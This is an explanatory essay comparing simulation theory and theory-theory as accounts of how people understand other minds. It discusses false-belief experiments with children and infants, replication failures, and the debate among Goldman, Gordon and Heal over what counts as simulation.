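# Understanding Other Minds With and Without Using One's Own: Simulation Theory and Theory-Theory

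## The question and the terms it needs

Mindreading, as philosophers and cognitive scientists use the word, is the capacity to represent other people's mental states and use them to explain or predict behavior. Philosophers also call it folk psychology, and psychologists call it mentalizing or theory of mind. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory of Mind* points out that the last name is awkward because it assumes one of the two main answers to how people do it. That answer is theory-theory, the view that people apply a body of knowledge about how minds work. The rival view, simulation theory, is that people apply their own mental processes to the other person's situation and use the result as their prediction.

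The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of Steve, who wants a banana and believes that there are none left at home but that the local grocery store still has some. A friend who knows what Steve wants and believes can easily predict that he will go to the store. The friend can also explain why Steve has just gone out, and can meet him at the store or use his absence to prepare a surprise party. The dispute is over how the friend gets from the facts about Steve to the prediction.

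She might use a rule. Suppose she knows, in some form, that if a person desires an outcome and believes that a certain action will bring it about, then, other things being equal, that person will decide to perform the action. Philosophers call this the law of the practical syllogism. She applies it to Steve's desire for a banana and his belief that going to the store will get him one, and deduces that he will decide to go to the store. She doesn't draw on her own taste in fruit or her own way of making decisions, so the rule would work equally well for a creature quite unlike her, provided it were true of that creature.

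Or she might put herself in Steve's place. She imagines wanting a banana, having none in the house and knowing that the store has some, and she lets her own decision-making work on these imagined inputs. The result is a decision to go to the store. Since she only imagined the want, she does not act on the decision, but predicts that Steve will make the same one. She does not consult a principle about what people with wants and beliefs tend to do. Her own ability to act on wants and beliefs is enough, so long as Steve's decision-making works much as hers does.

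Simulation and theory both lead to the prediction that the person will go to the grocery store, so a correct prediction does not show which one the predictor used. This is why the dispute has been so hard to settle.

Both accounts refer to beliefs and desires, which are mental states that combine an attitude with a content. Believing that the store has bananas and hoping that the store has bananas have the same content but differ in attitude. A belief represents the world as being a certain way and can therefore be false, whereas a desire is an urge towards some state of affairs and can be unsatisfied but not false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) sets out the standard view that a mindreader must at least attribute attitudes, attribute their contents, and understand how the attitudes bear on one another. The last condition matters in Steve's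 case because his desire alone would not give him a reason to go anywhere in particular, and if he believed that the store was shut, he might stay at home with the same desire.

Few adults and no small children could state the law of the practical syllogism. Theory-theorists reply that people know it tacitly, meaning that they hold the information and rely on it but typically cannot report it and may never notice using it. The usual comparison is with grammar. Davies (1994) begins laying out the debate with ordinary adults' ability to judge whether a sentence of their own language is grammatical, which most can do at once without being able to cite the rule.

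The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols illustrated the contrast with an analogy. Someone who wants to know how an airplane will behave in certain weather can work it out from the specifications and aerodynamic theory, or can build a model and test it. The analogy misleads in two ways. An engineer knows her aerodynamics explicitly, whereas the theory that theory-theorists propose is mostly unconscious. And someone who simulates Steve uses her own mind as the model instead of building one.

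### The false-belief task

A correct prediction may not even show that the predictor thought about a belief. Bloom and German (2000), repeating a point that the philosopher Daniel Dennett and others made in the 1970s, note that someone who knows there is chocolate in the basket may expect a person they see looking for food to try the basket simply because the chocolate is there. Steve's case has the same weakness. The store really does have bananas, so the friend could have predicted his errand from where the bananas are, without considering where Steve thinks they are. A proper test needs a situation in which the person's belief and the facts lead to different predictions.

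In *Beliefs about Beliefs*, the psychologists Wimmer and Perner (1983) showed children aged three to nine two sketches in which a character put an object in one place and went away, and someone then moved it. The children had to indicate where the character would look for it when he returned. The best-known later version of this test uses two puppets, Sally and Anne. Sally puts a toy in a basket and leaves the room, Anne moves the toy to a box, and Sally comes back. A child who expects Sally to look in the basket is going by what Sally believes, while a child who expects her to look in the box is going by where the toy is.

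None of Wimmer and Perner's three- to four-year-olds answered correctly in both sketches, compared with 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds. Forgetting explains little of this, since the four- to six-year-olds had forgotten where the object was at first in only about a fifth of their errors.

Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001), in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development*, pooled 178 studies and found the same pattern across countries and versions of the task, with younger preschoolers scoring below chance and older ones above it. A child who guessed would be right about half the time, but three-year-olds typically do worse because they say Sally will look where the toy now is. Most children begin to pass at around four. Some changes to the task help young children, but Wellman and his colleagues concluded that task difficulty could not explain the trend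 and that children's understanding of belief really changes in these years.

It is less clear how much passing the task proves. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) call false-belief tasks the field's litmus test, and researchers usually conclude that children who pass at four can think about a representation as a representation, something that may or may not fit the world. The psychologist William Fabricius disagrees. *Children Do Not Understand Concept of Others Having False Beliefs*, an article in Neuroscience News, describes an experiment in which his team added a third box. A boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in the blue box, his mother moves it to the green one, and a red box stays empty. Children who understand what Maxi believes should choose blue, but young children chose blue half the time and red half the time. They seem to have worked out that Maxi would choose the wrong box but not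 which one, which is enough to pass when there are only two boxes. If Fabricius is right, the usual age of four is too early by two years or more. However, his result does not call into question the three-year-olds' error, which is the more striking half of the original finding.

The task also does not decide between theory and simulation. A theory-theorist can describe the successful child as applying a principle, roughly that people go on believing what they last saw until something corrects them. Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, describes the same success in terms of simulation. The observer's planning system starts from the facts as the observer takes them to be. To predict what Sally will do, the observer has to disconnect one of those facts (the toy has moved) and feed in an "as if" fact (the toy is still in the basket). A three-year-old who wrongly predicts that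 Sally will go to the box could therefore be lacking a concept or principle, as the theory-theorist would say, or failing to make the disconnection Gordon describes.

### From Hume to 1986

Simulationists trace the idea that people know others by coming to share their states to David Hume (1739) and Adam Smith (1759), who wrote of sympathy, and to Theodor Lipps (1903), who wrote of *Einfühlung*, or "empathy". Some add the *Verstehen* tradition in the philosophy of history. In the present debate, "empathy" means coming to be in a state like another person's as a way of knowing that state. It does not imply goodwill and is distinct from "sympathy", which now means being moved by another person's good or harm. The opposing idea dates from 1956, when the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars suggested that the everyday grasp of mental states is fundamentally theoretical. In 1978 David Premack and Guy Woodruff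 asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, primatologists answered no and set the question aside, while researchers on children, including Wimmer and Perner, took it up. In 1986 two philosophers working independently, Robert Gordon and Jane Heal, published papers against the theoretical view, which had become the received one. In *Replication and Functionalism* (1986, reprinted 2003), Heal objects to the picture on which people view one another as they view stars, clouds or geological formations, and must guess from outside at what is inside. She argues that people instead replicate one another's thinking. Gordon's paper drew developmental psychologists into the debate because it discussed the false-belief findings. Paul Harris argued for simulation, and Alison Gopnik and Perner argued against it. Perner has since adopted a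 hybrid account, on which mindreading uses both simulation and theory.

### Three ways of using one's own mind

Simulationists soon disagreed so much about what simulation is that Stich and Nichols proposed dropping the word in 1997. By then Heal herself had accepted, in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, that the whole dispute might turn out to be illusory, and she urged close attention to how people state it. The phrase "using one's own mind" causes some of the confusion because it can mean at least three things.

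Simulation can mean reusing one's own mental mechanisms to understand someone else. A chess player who wants to predict her opponent's next move can imagine being in the opponent's place, with the opponent's goals and beliefs, and let her own decision-making pick a move. The mechanism that normally chooses her moves is then running off-line, which means that she doesn't act on its output. Mechanisms for feeling might be reused in the same way, if seeing a disgusted face activates some of the mechanisms that produce disgust.

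It can also mean introspection, the detection of one's own mental states by a method that does not work on other people's. Alvin Goldman, the philosopher who did most to make simulation theory prominent, includes introspection in his model. The chess player first simulates, then introspects the result and classifies it as a decision to move the knight, and only then judges that her opponent has made that decision. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on simulation concludes that, on Goldman's view, one must be able to ascribe mental states to oneself before one can ascribe them to others in this way.

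Gordon rejects that step as needless and wasteful. When a pedestrian steps aside, an onlooker explains it by the puddle in the path. She does not first detect her own belief that there is a puddle and then infer a similar belief in the pedestrian. The puddle enters her planning system simply as a fact, not marked as hers or the pedestrian's, and she treats it as a fact for both of them unless her prediction goes wrong. If Gordon is right, people can constantly use their own minds to understand others while rarely introspecting. People could also introspect without simulating. Someone might notice that she snaps at people when she is tired, generalize from this, and apply the generalization to a tired colleague. She would be using introspection to build a theory, without running any of her own mental processes off-line.

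The remaining sense is more abstract and involves having a concept of oneself as a subject. Gordon has argued that to represent something as having a mind is to represent it as another "I", in whose place one could imagine oneself. On this view, one's own mind supplies the idea of a mind, whatever method one then uses to find out what another mind contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, which Gordon co-wrote, leaves open how much this matters. A creature without the concept might still use a theory of others' internal states to explain and predict their behavior and coordinate with them, without ever thinking of those states as belonging to an "I".

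So whether a mind can predict others without using itself may depend on which sense of "using itself" is meant. Even if people do not introspect when they predict others, they may still reuse their own mental processes, and a predictor that did neither might still need the concept of a subject.

### What people do and what any mind must do

A further distinction, independent of these three, is between a descriptive question and a modal one, which concerns what is possible or necessary. The descriptive question is how human beings in fact arrive at their views of other minds, and the modal question is whether any mind that understood others would have to do it that way. Goldman takes simulation theory as an answer to the descriptive question. He treats it as a hypothesis in cognitive science, to which philosophers contribute as theoretical physicists contribute to physics, by shaping theories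 that experimenters then test. Heal wrote in 1998 that this view is confused, and that it is "an a priori truth" that simulation must have a substantial role in the account of psychological understanding. Her claim concerns understanding at the level of whole persons and their thoughts, so no brain scan could refute it. It is also about "our" understanding, so extending it to every possible mind takes further argument.

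Experiments on children, patients and brains bear directly only on the descriptive question. Even if they showed that every human prediction of another person involves reuse, that would be a fact about one species. Gordon himself explains it by economy, since a system that can use itself as a stand-in has little reason to maintain a general theory of systems like itself. This argument is reasonable for a primate with a limited brain and neighbours much like itself. It is much weaker for a predictor with spare capacity, or for one that does not resemble the things it predicts.

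Some simulationists, among them Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft, grant that people sometimes predict without simulation. If Little Jimmy is happy every time he finds a dollar, and he has just found one, it follows logically that he is happy now. One clear case like this refutes the claim that mindreading must always be simulation. It does not show that people could rely on rules alone, because rules about people have exceptions. Anyone can think of circumstances in which finding a dollar would not please Jimmy, or would even upset him, but few people have a list of them. Simulationists suspect that people spot these exceptions by imagining themselves in Jimmy's position, and so use simulation to check whether a rule applies even when they seem to be using only the rule. Theory-theorists have to reply that people know enough about minds to handle such cases without simulation.

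## Predicting others from knowledge about minds

According to theory-theory, a mindreader derives what a person will do next from two kinds of knowledge. The first is knowledge about that person, such as what she wants or where she is looking. The second is a set of generalizations that connect mental states with what people perceive, with what they do and with other mental states. The philosopher Adam Morton, who named theory-theory in 1980, meant the name as a reminder that the view is itself a theory, and not an obviously true one.

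The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two sample generalizations, both of which hold other things being equal. Under the law of sight, a person will see an object if she is in front of it, has her eyes on it, has a working visual system and is in good viewing conditions. The law of the practical syllogism could take Steve's friend from his desire for a banana and his belief about the store to his decision to go there.

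Suppose that an onlooker knows that Rosa wants a copy of *The New York Times*, and notices her outside a newsagent's. He could reach a prediction in five steps:

1. Rosa wants a copy of the newspaper. (He knows this about her.)
2. She is standing in front of a window full of copies, in good light, with her eyes on them. (He observes this.)
3. Other things being equal, she sees the copies. (This follows from line 2 and the law of sight.)
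4. She believes that she can get a copy by going into the shop. (This follows from line 3, if people generally believe what they see and draw the obvious conclusions.)
5. Other things being equal, she will decide to go into the shop. (This follows from lines 1 and 4 and the law of the practical syllogism.)

Even this small prediction needs more than the two laws. Line 4 relies on a further generalization about seeing and believing, and the step from Rosa's decision to her walking would require another. Theory-theorists accept this because they see the two laws as examples from a large network.

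Like Steve's friend when she uses a rule, the onlooker does not draw on his own wants and habits. He could derive line 5 even if he had been blind from birth, as long as he had learned the law of sight. The philosopher David Lewis went further and held that such generalizations fix what words like "belief" and "desire" mean. On his view, understanding what a belief is requires knowing the role beliefs play among perceptions, desires and actions. Lewis thought these generalizations were platitudes everyone accepts, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that his own philosophical commitments probably shaped his sense of what everyone accepts.

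### Filling in "other things being equal"

Rosa might see the newspapers and still walk on because smoke is coming out of the door, or because her former husband works behind the counter. Exceptions like these, and like the one in the example of Little Jimmy's dollar, raise the hardest objection to theory-theory. A theorist could add each exception to the law, but there would always be more to add, and people recognize exceptions they have never met before. Simulationists suspect that people do this by imagining themselves in the other person's place.

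A theory-theorist can reply that generalizations outside psychology also have open-ended exceptions. A match lights when someone strikes it, other things being equal, and people know that a wet match is an exception without using their own minds as a model. They evidently handle such exceptions by drawing on what they know about how things work. To predict Rosa, they may need to know about fires and divorces as well as minds, but they already have that knowledge.

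The philosopher Heidi Maibom has a more developed reply, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. She argues that people's knowledge of minds consists of adjustable models rather than fixed laws. A model of someone who wants something and acts to get it leaves most details open, and the mindreader fills them in from what she knows about the case. The mindreader does not need a list of exceptions, because she can add the smoke to the model as another fact about Rosa's situation.

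Maibom's reply explains where the extra knowledge goes. It is less clear how the mindreader finds the relevant piece so quickly, or how she knows that a fire outweighs a newspaper and a light drizzle does not. Someone who simulates needs no extra knowledge for this weighing, because her own decision-making does it whenever she chooses for herself. A theory-theorist has to suppose that people also store information about how much various things matter to others. They may, but that is a lot to store. The objection therefore makes theory-theory look like a demanding account of how people predict one another. It does not show that prediction from knowledge alone is impossible, and it would not be a problem for a predictor that had enough facts about what people care about.

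### Learned or built in

Theory-theorists disagree about where the knowledge comes from. Alison Gopnik, Henry Wellman and Andrew Meltzoff hold that children work it out as scientists do, though Gopnik came to prefer describing the scientist as a big child. A child begins with a simple theory of mind, collects evidence, and revises the theory when people do things it did not predict. She relies only on the general ability to learn from evidence that she also uses to learn about physical objects. On this account, each child constructs the concept of belief for herself, usually has a concept of false belief by about four, and continues making smaller changes to her theory into adulthood.

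Alan Leslie, Brian Scholl and Peter Carruthers think much of the theory is innate. They locate its core in a module, a mental mechanism that does one job and matures on its own timetable. Experience triggers and tunes the module but does not supply its basic concepts. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's original description, a module is also fast because it has little access to the rest of what a person knows. He added that damage can impair a module while sparing other abilities. Some psychologists have explained autism as the result of damage to such a module. Others question how much this explains, and advocates of neurodiversity object to treating autistic people's thinking as a deficit.

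The psychologist Cecilia Heyes takes a position in between, comparing mindreading to literacy. Reading is a specialized and largely automatic skill, but people get it from their culture, not their genes. If mindreading is like that, people in different societies may have different theories of mind.

The two main accounts lead to different predictions about young children. If children construct the concept of belief at around four, then a younger child should fail any test that really requires it, whether or not the test uses words. If the concept is innate, three-year-olds must be failing for some other reason, such as limited memory, language or self-control, and an easier test should reveal the concept much earlier. *Is Implicit Theory of Mind the 'Real Deal'?* (2016) describes one possible reason for the failure. A selection process chooses among the beliefs the other person might have,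 and by default it picks the one the child holds herself. To choose a false belief, the child has to inhibit that default, which a three-year-old may be unable to do even though she has the concept.

### False beliefs before the age of two

*Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* (Zimmer, 2025) describes a nonverbal test that the psychologists Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported in 2005. Infants of 15 months watched a person play with a toy, hide it in one of two boxes and later reach into that box. The toy then changed places, and the person had either a true or a false belief about its location. Finally, she reached into one of the boxes and paused while the experimenters measured how long the infants looked. The method relies on infants looking longer at events they do not expect. When the person had a false belief, the infants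 looked longer if she reached for the box that held the toy, as though they had expected her to reach for the other one.

The infants might only have thought that the person did not know where the toy was and would therefore search in the wrong place. Victoria Southgate and her colleagues designed a stricter test in 2007, which measured where children looked before anyone searched. A puppet bear hid a ball while an actor watched, then removed it from the scene while the actor was facing away. When the actor turned back, 25-month-olds looked towards the box where the actor would wrongly expect to find the ball.

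Josef Perner and Ted Ruffman suggested that children could do all this with a rule about behavior, such as that people look for things where they last saw them. Buttelmann (2014) tried to rule this out with a helping task for 18-month-olds, who first learned that certain boxes held blocks. An experimenter then reached for one of these boxes, which now held a spoon, and the infants could give her either a spoon or a block. Their choice depended on whether she knew about the switch. *Toddlers social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (Woo, 2022) reports a further result that is hard to explain by a rule about searching. Toddlers watched agents open boxes for someone who wanted a toy. If the agents had not seen the toy move, the toddlers preferred the one who opened the box where it used to be, seemingly because that agent meant to help and the other helped only by accident.

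But many of the early results have not held up. Zimmer lists two failed attempts to replicate Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment and five to replicate Southgate's, one of which involved some of the original researchers. Doerrenberg, Rakoczy and Liszkowski (2018) tried four measures on 66 two-year-olds and could not replicate the results for anticipatory looking or for communicative interaction. In Louisa Kulke and Hannes Rakoczy's survey of 65 published and unpublished studies, failures and partial successes outnumbered full successes. In many of the failed replications, children did not look ahead even in the practice trials, where they only had to expect a person to go for what she wanted. This suggests that the method was poor, regardless of what infants understand.

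Believers and doubters, including Baillargeon, then worked together on a project called ManyBabies 2. Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues (2025), in *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults*, tested 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults. They began with the difference between knowing and not knowing, which is simpler than false belief. Everyone watched an animated bear chase a mouse through a forked tunnel with a box at each exit. In the practice trials, the bear always came out on the side where the mouse had hidden, and both toddlers and adults learned to look there in advance. In the test, the mouse moved from one box to the other, and the bear either watched it move or saw neither hiding place. The film froze for four seconds with the bear inside the tunnel.

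The adults behaved as the researchers had predicted. They spent about 58% of their looking time at the exits on the mouse's side when the bear knew where the mouse was, and about 38% when it did not, according to estimates in the full manuscript, which Zimmer includes in her thesis. The toddlers did the reverse, with about 56% when the bear knew and 66% when it did not. Nobody has a good explanation for this. The toddlers glanced between the two animals less often than the adults, so they may have been watching the mouse rather than checking what the bear could see. The researchers also consider the possibility, which credits the toddlers with much more understanding, that they expected the mouse to help the ignorant bear by signaling where it was.

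The result makes anticipatory looking a weak basis for claims about what toddlers understand. It does not directly test Onishi and Baillargeon's claim, because the experiment tested understanding of knowledge rather than false belief, and measured where children looked in advance rather than how long they looked afterwards. Powell, Hobbs and colleagues (2017) had pointed out that children could pass some of the infant tests by tracking only who knows what, without understanding false belief. Toddlers in the ManyBabies experiment did not show even that ability. Some positive findings from looking times and from helping remain, but they need large replications. The change at around age four on spoken tasks has replicated many times. The infant experiments once looked like strong evidence for an innate concept of belief, but at present they cannot establish whether children learn the concept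 or are born with it.

A solid infant result would not have refuted simulation theory either. Simulationists could say that infants can manage the disconnection Gordon describes when a task is easy, even though three-year-olds fail to when it is hard. Module theorists, who hold that people attribute their own beliefs to others by default, would expect much the same.

### Other ways to leave oneself out

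Daniel Dennett's account, like theory-theory, explains how people can predict others without using themselves as a model. He proposes that people take the "intentional stance", in which they treat something as a rational agent, work out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and predict that it will act rationally on them. A person playing against a chess program can expect it to save its queen without knowing how it works or assuming that it works the way she does. According to Dennett, beliefs and desires need only be convenient devices for prediction, like a center of gravity. Some philosophers therefore class his view as a modest kind of theory-theory, while others consider it a rival.

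The intentional stance assumes that agents are rational instead of drawing on detailed knowledge of psychology, so it works best on agents that are rational and helps little in predicting people's systematic errors. It may also still depend on the predictor's own way of thinking. To work out what it would be rational for the chess program to do, she has to think about chess, using the same reasoning that she uses to choose her own moves. She could avoid this by calculating the best move from explicit rules, but people rarely predict one another that way.

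A predictor could also ignore beliefs and use only goals and the actual situation. The psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra call this the teleological stance and attribute it to infants. If someone walks around a wall to reach a ball, an infant taking this stance will expect her to walk straight to it once the wall is gone, because that is now the efficient way to get it. Baillargeon, Scott and Bian (2016) agree that infants expect agents to act efficiently, but add that infants also expect them to act consistently with their mental states. This matters when someone is mistaken, because a child who considered only the goal and the facts would expect Sally to go to the box where the toy now is, which is the mistake three-year-olds make. Later accounts of inverse planning use the same idea of efficient action to infer goals and beliefs from what people do.

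Rules about behavior are even simpler, since they mention neither beliefs nor goals, and they are very hard to refute. Whenever an experimenter shows that a child or an animal predicts correctly from what someone has seen, a skeptic can propose a rule that links the same visible facts directly to the same behavior. In 1998, Heyes suggested looking instead for evidence that subjects project their own experience onto others. If an animal learned from its own experience how a barrier affects its view, and then expected the barrier to affect another animal in the same way, it would be using itself as a guide rather than following a rule about how others behave. The best evidence against behavior rules would therefore also be evidence for something like simulation.

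Shaun Gallagher, a philosopher in the phenomenological tradition, doubts that people usually need any of these methods. In his view, people interacting with each other can mostly see what the other is trying to do from her face, her movements and the shared situation, and they respond without working out hidden mental states. He thinks psychologists have exaggerated the importance of mindreading by testing people as spectators. A child in a false-belief task watches Sally and answers questions about her, but does not interact with her. In *Simulation trouble*, Gallagher (2007) makes a similar objection to simulation theory, arguing that people do not ordinarily understand one another by deliberately imagining themselves in another's place.

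Some developmental evidence fits this picture. Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) propose that children first understand beliefs in practice, by responding appropriately to a misinformed person in front of them, and can judge such a person's perspective from outside only at preschool age. Köymen, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Three-year-old children understand the false beliefs of their partner*, had 84 three-year-olds decide together with a partner which box a toy was in. The children told the partner where it was, and gave reasons, more often when the partner had a false belief than a true one. Children of this age usually fail the standard task, so being involved seems to help.

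These children were still keeping track of what their partner got wrong. Their behavior supports Gallagher's claim that the spectator's task is a poor guide to everyday understanding, but it gives less support to the claim that we understand others in everyday life without keeping track of their beliefs. Gallagher's account also explains the most when both people are present and can correct each other as they go. When Steve's friend plans a surprise party while he is at the store, she can't interact with him and has to work out when he will come home.

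## Predicting others by running one's own mind

Steve's friend could also plan his party by simulation, if she can run her own decision-making on his behalf without acting on the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of Frank to explain how this could work. Frank wants a beer, knows he is standing in front of Central Café, and believes he can buy a beer there. His decision-making mechanism takes in these states and produces a decision to enter the café, so he goes in.

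Suppose that a colleague across town wants to predict what Frank will do. She is not outside the café and doesn't want a beer, so she has to run her own decision-making mechanism off-line, on an imagined desire and imagined beliefs. It produces an imagined decision to go in, so she predicts that Frank will go in. Afterwards she has to discard the imagined states, or she would believe that she was outside Central Café.

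Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, divide this proposal into two hypotheses. One is that mechanisms that normally work on real beliefs and desires can also work on pretend ones. The other is that the mind can use the resulting decision to make a prediction without acting on it. For the prediction to be right, the pretend states must also have the same content as the other person's and, for desires, the same strength. A craving for beer might get Frank across the street in pouring rain when a mild wish would not.

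Simulationists think that people start by treating the other person as if she believed and wanted what they do. This works well enough when both are in the same situation. When their situations differ, the simulator imagines being in the other person's. Sometimes she also has to imagine having the other person's outlook. For example, a person who finds candidate A the obvious choice in an election may remember how an acquaintance talks, dresses and spends his evenings, and use this to imagine seeing things as he does, much as an actor prepares for a part. She may then find herself choosing candidate B. Holding back her own preferences while she does this takes effort.

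The main attraction of simulation theory is that, as Gordon points out, it requires people to store less knowledge. The colleague needs a decision-making mechanism anyway, so she doesn't need to store the law of the practical syllogism as well. In *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, Gordon compares this to video compression. Each frame of a film is usually almost identical to the one before, so it is efficient to treat each frame as a prediction of the next and store only the differences. He suggests that people similarly treat their own view of a situation as a prediction of everyone else's and put effort only into the exceptions.

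Gordon also doubts that people learn rules such as "people avoid puddles" by watching one another. He thinks they project their own dislike of wet feet onto others. If there is a puddle on the track in a hundred-meter race, a spectator has no rule for predicting whether a runner will go around it or straight through. She weighs wet feet against lost time as she would if she were running, and her prediction may depend on whether it is a practice run.

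However, Stich and Nichols point out that simulation also needs extra equipment: something to generate pretend beliefs and desires, and something to stop pretend decisions from becoming actions. Simulationists can answer that people already have this equipment because they need it for planning. Someone deciding whether to take a job supposes that she has taken it and considers what would follow. If predicting other people draws on the same ability, it needs little else. Even so, the argument from economy shows only that simulation would be a sensible way to build a mind like ours, not that our minds work that way.

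### Being in a situation and imagining it

A much simpler way to use one's own mind as a model is to do what the other person will do and see what happens. An Ames room is a distorted room that can make a dog look much larger than a man. Someone can find out how the room will look to the next visitor by looking through the viewing window herself, without studying the human visual system. Stich can predict what Nichols will get when he adds 123, 456 and 789 by doing the sum himself. Nichols could even find out how a drug will affect Stich by taking it first.

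Stich and Nichols call this actual-situation simulation and accept that people do it, but it doesn't help with most predictions. Someone predicting how Martha will react to losing her house would not give up her own house to find out, and nobody can simply adopt a belief she thinks is false. In these cases the predictor would have to use what Stich and Nichols call pretense-driven off-line simulation, as Frank's colleague does.

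People can make predictions by looking through a window without having a mind that can run on pretend inputs, so such predictions are no evidence that they can also do what Frank's colleague does. Stich and Nichols complain that simulationists use "simulation" for both, and Heal herself gives a sum as an example. If the word is that broad, they say, simulation theory is easily shown to be right, but we learn very little from it.

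### What makes one state a simulation of another

Simulationists have tried to define "simulation" more exactly. The simplest proposal is that one mental state simulates another if the two are similar in significant respects, such as their content, their role in the mind, what they feel like or their basis in the brain. If Lisa is looking at a yellow banana and someone elsewhere is visualizing one, the visual image resembles Lisa's experience, so the proposal correctly counts it as a simulation of that experience.

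This definition has a problem, because resemblance is symmetrical. If the image resembles Lisa's experience, her experience also resembles the image, so the definition implies that Lisa, who is simply looking at a banana, is simulating someone else's imagination. Goldman therefore added that the simulating state must fulfil one of its functions by resembling the other state. Visual images plausibly have the function of resembling visual experiences, but not the reverse.

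The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that this still fails to separate simulation from theory. In one example, Rosanna the Super-Reasoner knows a vast amount about vision. She uses this knowledge to work out what an image of a yellow banana should be like, and produces one without using her visual mechanism. Her image resembles Lisa's experience and fulfils its function by doing so, but she produced it in just the way theory-theory describes.

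*The Concept of Simulation in Control-Theoretic Accounts of Motor Control* (Herschbach, 2008) uses two examples to explain a distinction of Goldman's that helps to show what has gone wrong. A computer model of the weather contains descriptions of the weather and rules for updating them, but nothing in the computer behaves like a storm. A scale model of the solar system represents the planets by having parts with the same relative sizes and orbits. According to simulation theory, people understand each other in the second way, by having states like the other person's. Rosanna's image is like Lisa's experience, but the process that produced it applies rules to descriptions, as the weather model does.

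Hurley therefore defined simulation by reuse. A mechanism is in use when it performs its primary function, as the visual mechanism does in seeing, and in reuse when it does something else, such as producing a visual image. On her definition, one state simulates another if it comes from reusing the type of mechanism whose ordinary use produced the other state. This excludes Rosanna, but Goldman found a counterexample to it too. Someone who visualizes the Golden Gate Bridge while Lisa looks at her banana is reusing the type of mechanism that she is using, but he is obviously not simulating her experience.

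The encyclopedia's solution is to require both. A mental state M* is a simulation of a mental state M if and only if:

- M* resembles M in significant respects;
- M comes from a process that uses a certain type of mechanism; and
- M* comes from a process that reuses a mechanism of the same type.

The imagined decision of Frank's colleague meets all these conditions.

Heal worries instead that the definition depends too much on how the brain happens to work. Suppose people have one decision-making mechanism for real beliefs and desires and another for imagined ones, and both follow the same logical principles. The colleague would then not be reusing anything, yet it seems odd to conclude that she isn't simulating Frank. Currie and Ravenscroft reply that a single mechanism is more economical, and that people can combine imagined and real beliefs when they reason. Someone who imagines that Rome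 is in France, and really believes that people in France speak French, can conclude within her imagination that people in Rome speak French.

The definition does not mention other people, so a state can meet it by accident. If Napoleon pictured a red apple one night in 1815, he was simulating the experience of someone who saw a red apple yesterday. Defenders accept this odd result because they want a technical definition to build a theory on, not one that matches ordinary usage. But under this definition, simulation could occur in the mind and still play no part in mindreading, so simulationists have to show both that it occurs and that people use it to understand each other.

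### Deliberate and automatic simulation

Goldman divides simulation into two levels. High-level simulation, such as imagining Frank's position outside the café, is typically conscious and voluntary, and does not need a perceptual trigger. Low-level simulation is typically automatic and unconscious, and perception triggers it, as when the sight of a disgusted face activates a mirror mechanism for disgust.

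The best evidence that people can reuse a mechanism in high-level simulation comes from vision. Visualizing something activates some of the brain areas involved in seeing it, and people's eyes move in similar ways in both cases. Patients with certain kinds of brain damage ignore the left half of what is in front of them and also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine.

There is less evidence for beliefs and decisions, which matter more in predicting Frank. Imagined beliefs lead to further imagined beliefs much as real beliefs lead to real ones, as in the example of Rome. The simplest explanation is that one mechanism handles both, and evolution may well have reused an existing mechanism instead of producing another, though according to the encyclopedia, direct evidence for this is scarce. Goldman adds that remembering the past, imagining the future, finding one's way and taking another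 person's perspective all involve the same core brain network. This fits his view that imagination controls all high-level simulation, but it doesn't show that imagination runs the mechanism for making real decisions.

### Goldman, Gordon and Heal

Even if people simulate each other, they still have to use the simulation to form a belief about the other person. Goldman divides the process into simulation, introspection and judgment, the three stages the chess player went through to predict a move. These stages apply to reasoning as well as to decisions. If Tom believes that Fido is a dog and that all dogs enjoy watching TV, a simulator who imagines believing both will form the imagined belief that Fido enjoys watching TV, and can then attribute that belief to Tom. For Goldman, only the final judgment is an act of mindreading, and the simulation is one of its causes.

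Gordon thinks the simulation itself can be the understanding. He uses an example from a study by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which Mr. Crane and Mr. Tees share a limousine to the airport and arrive 30 minutes after their flights were due to leave. Mr. Crane's flight left on time, but Mr. Tees's was late and left only five minutes before they arrived. In the study, 96% of people said Mr. Tees was more upset.

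On Gordon's account, people get this answer by becoming Mr. Tees in imagination, much as an actor becomes a character, so that "I" refers to him. They do not work out how they themselves would feel and then transfer the feeling to him. Once they have become him in imagination, they are already representing his state of mind and do not need to apply the concept of being upset. To put one of his beliefs into words, they can ask what is true of the world from his point of view, a method Gordon calls an ascent routine.

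In his later work, Gordon describes the change as gradual. People begin by projecting their own perspective *onto* someone else and, as they make corrections, move towards projecting themselves *into* the other person's perspective. They rarely need to complete this shift, because most of the facts and dangers around them are the same for everyone.

Several philosophers, including Heal and Goldman, reject the idea that a simulation could itself be an act of mindreading. Lisa might see John's disgusted face and feel a trace of disgust without judging that he is disgusted, or even connecting the feeling with him. Gordon replies that representing a person's state does not require a judgment. This is plausible when people respond to each other quickly and without reflection, and it would explain how a small child can understand someone while having few concepts of mental states. It is less plausible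 for Steve's friend, who has to remember all afternoon that she knows about the party and he does not, and make plans around that difference.

Heal argues that people can simulate a mental process only when it starts from states with content, ends in a state with content, and connects them in a rational or intelligible way. If someone wants sushi and believes that she can order it by calling Yama Sushi, another person can simulate her and predict that she will call, because her desire and belief make sense of that decision. But if she has taken a drug, its effect on her mood does not follow from the content of anything she thinks, so predicting it requires knowing what the drug does.

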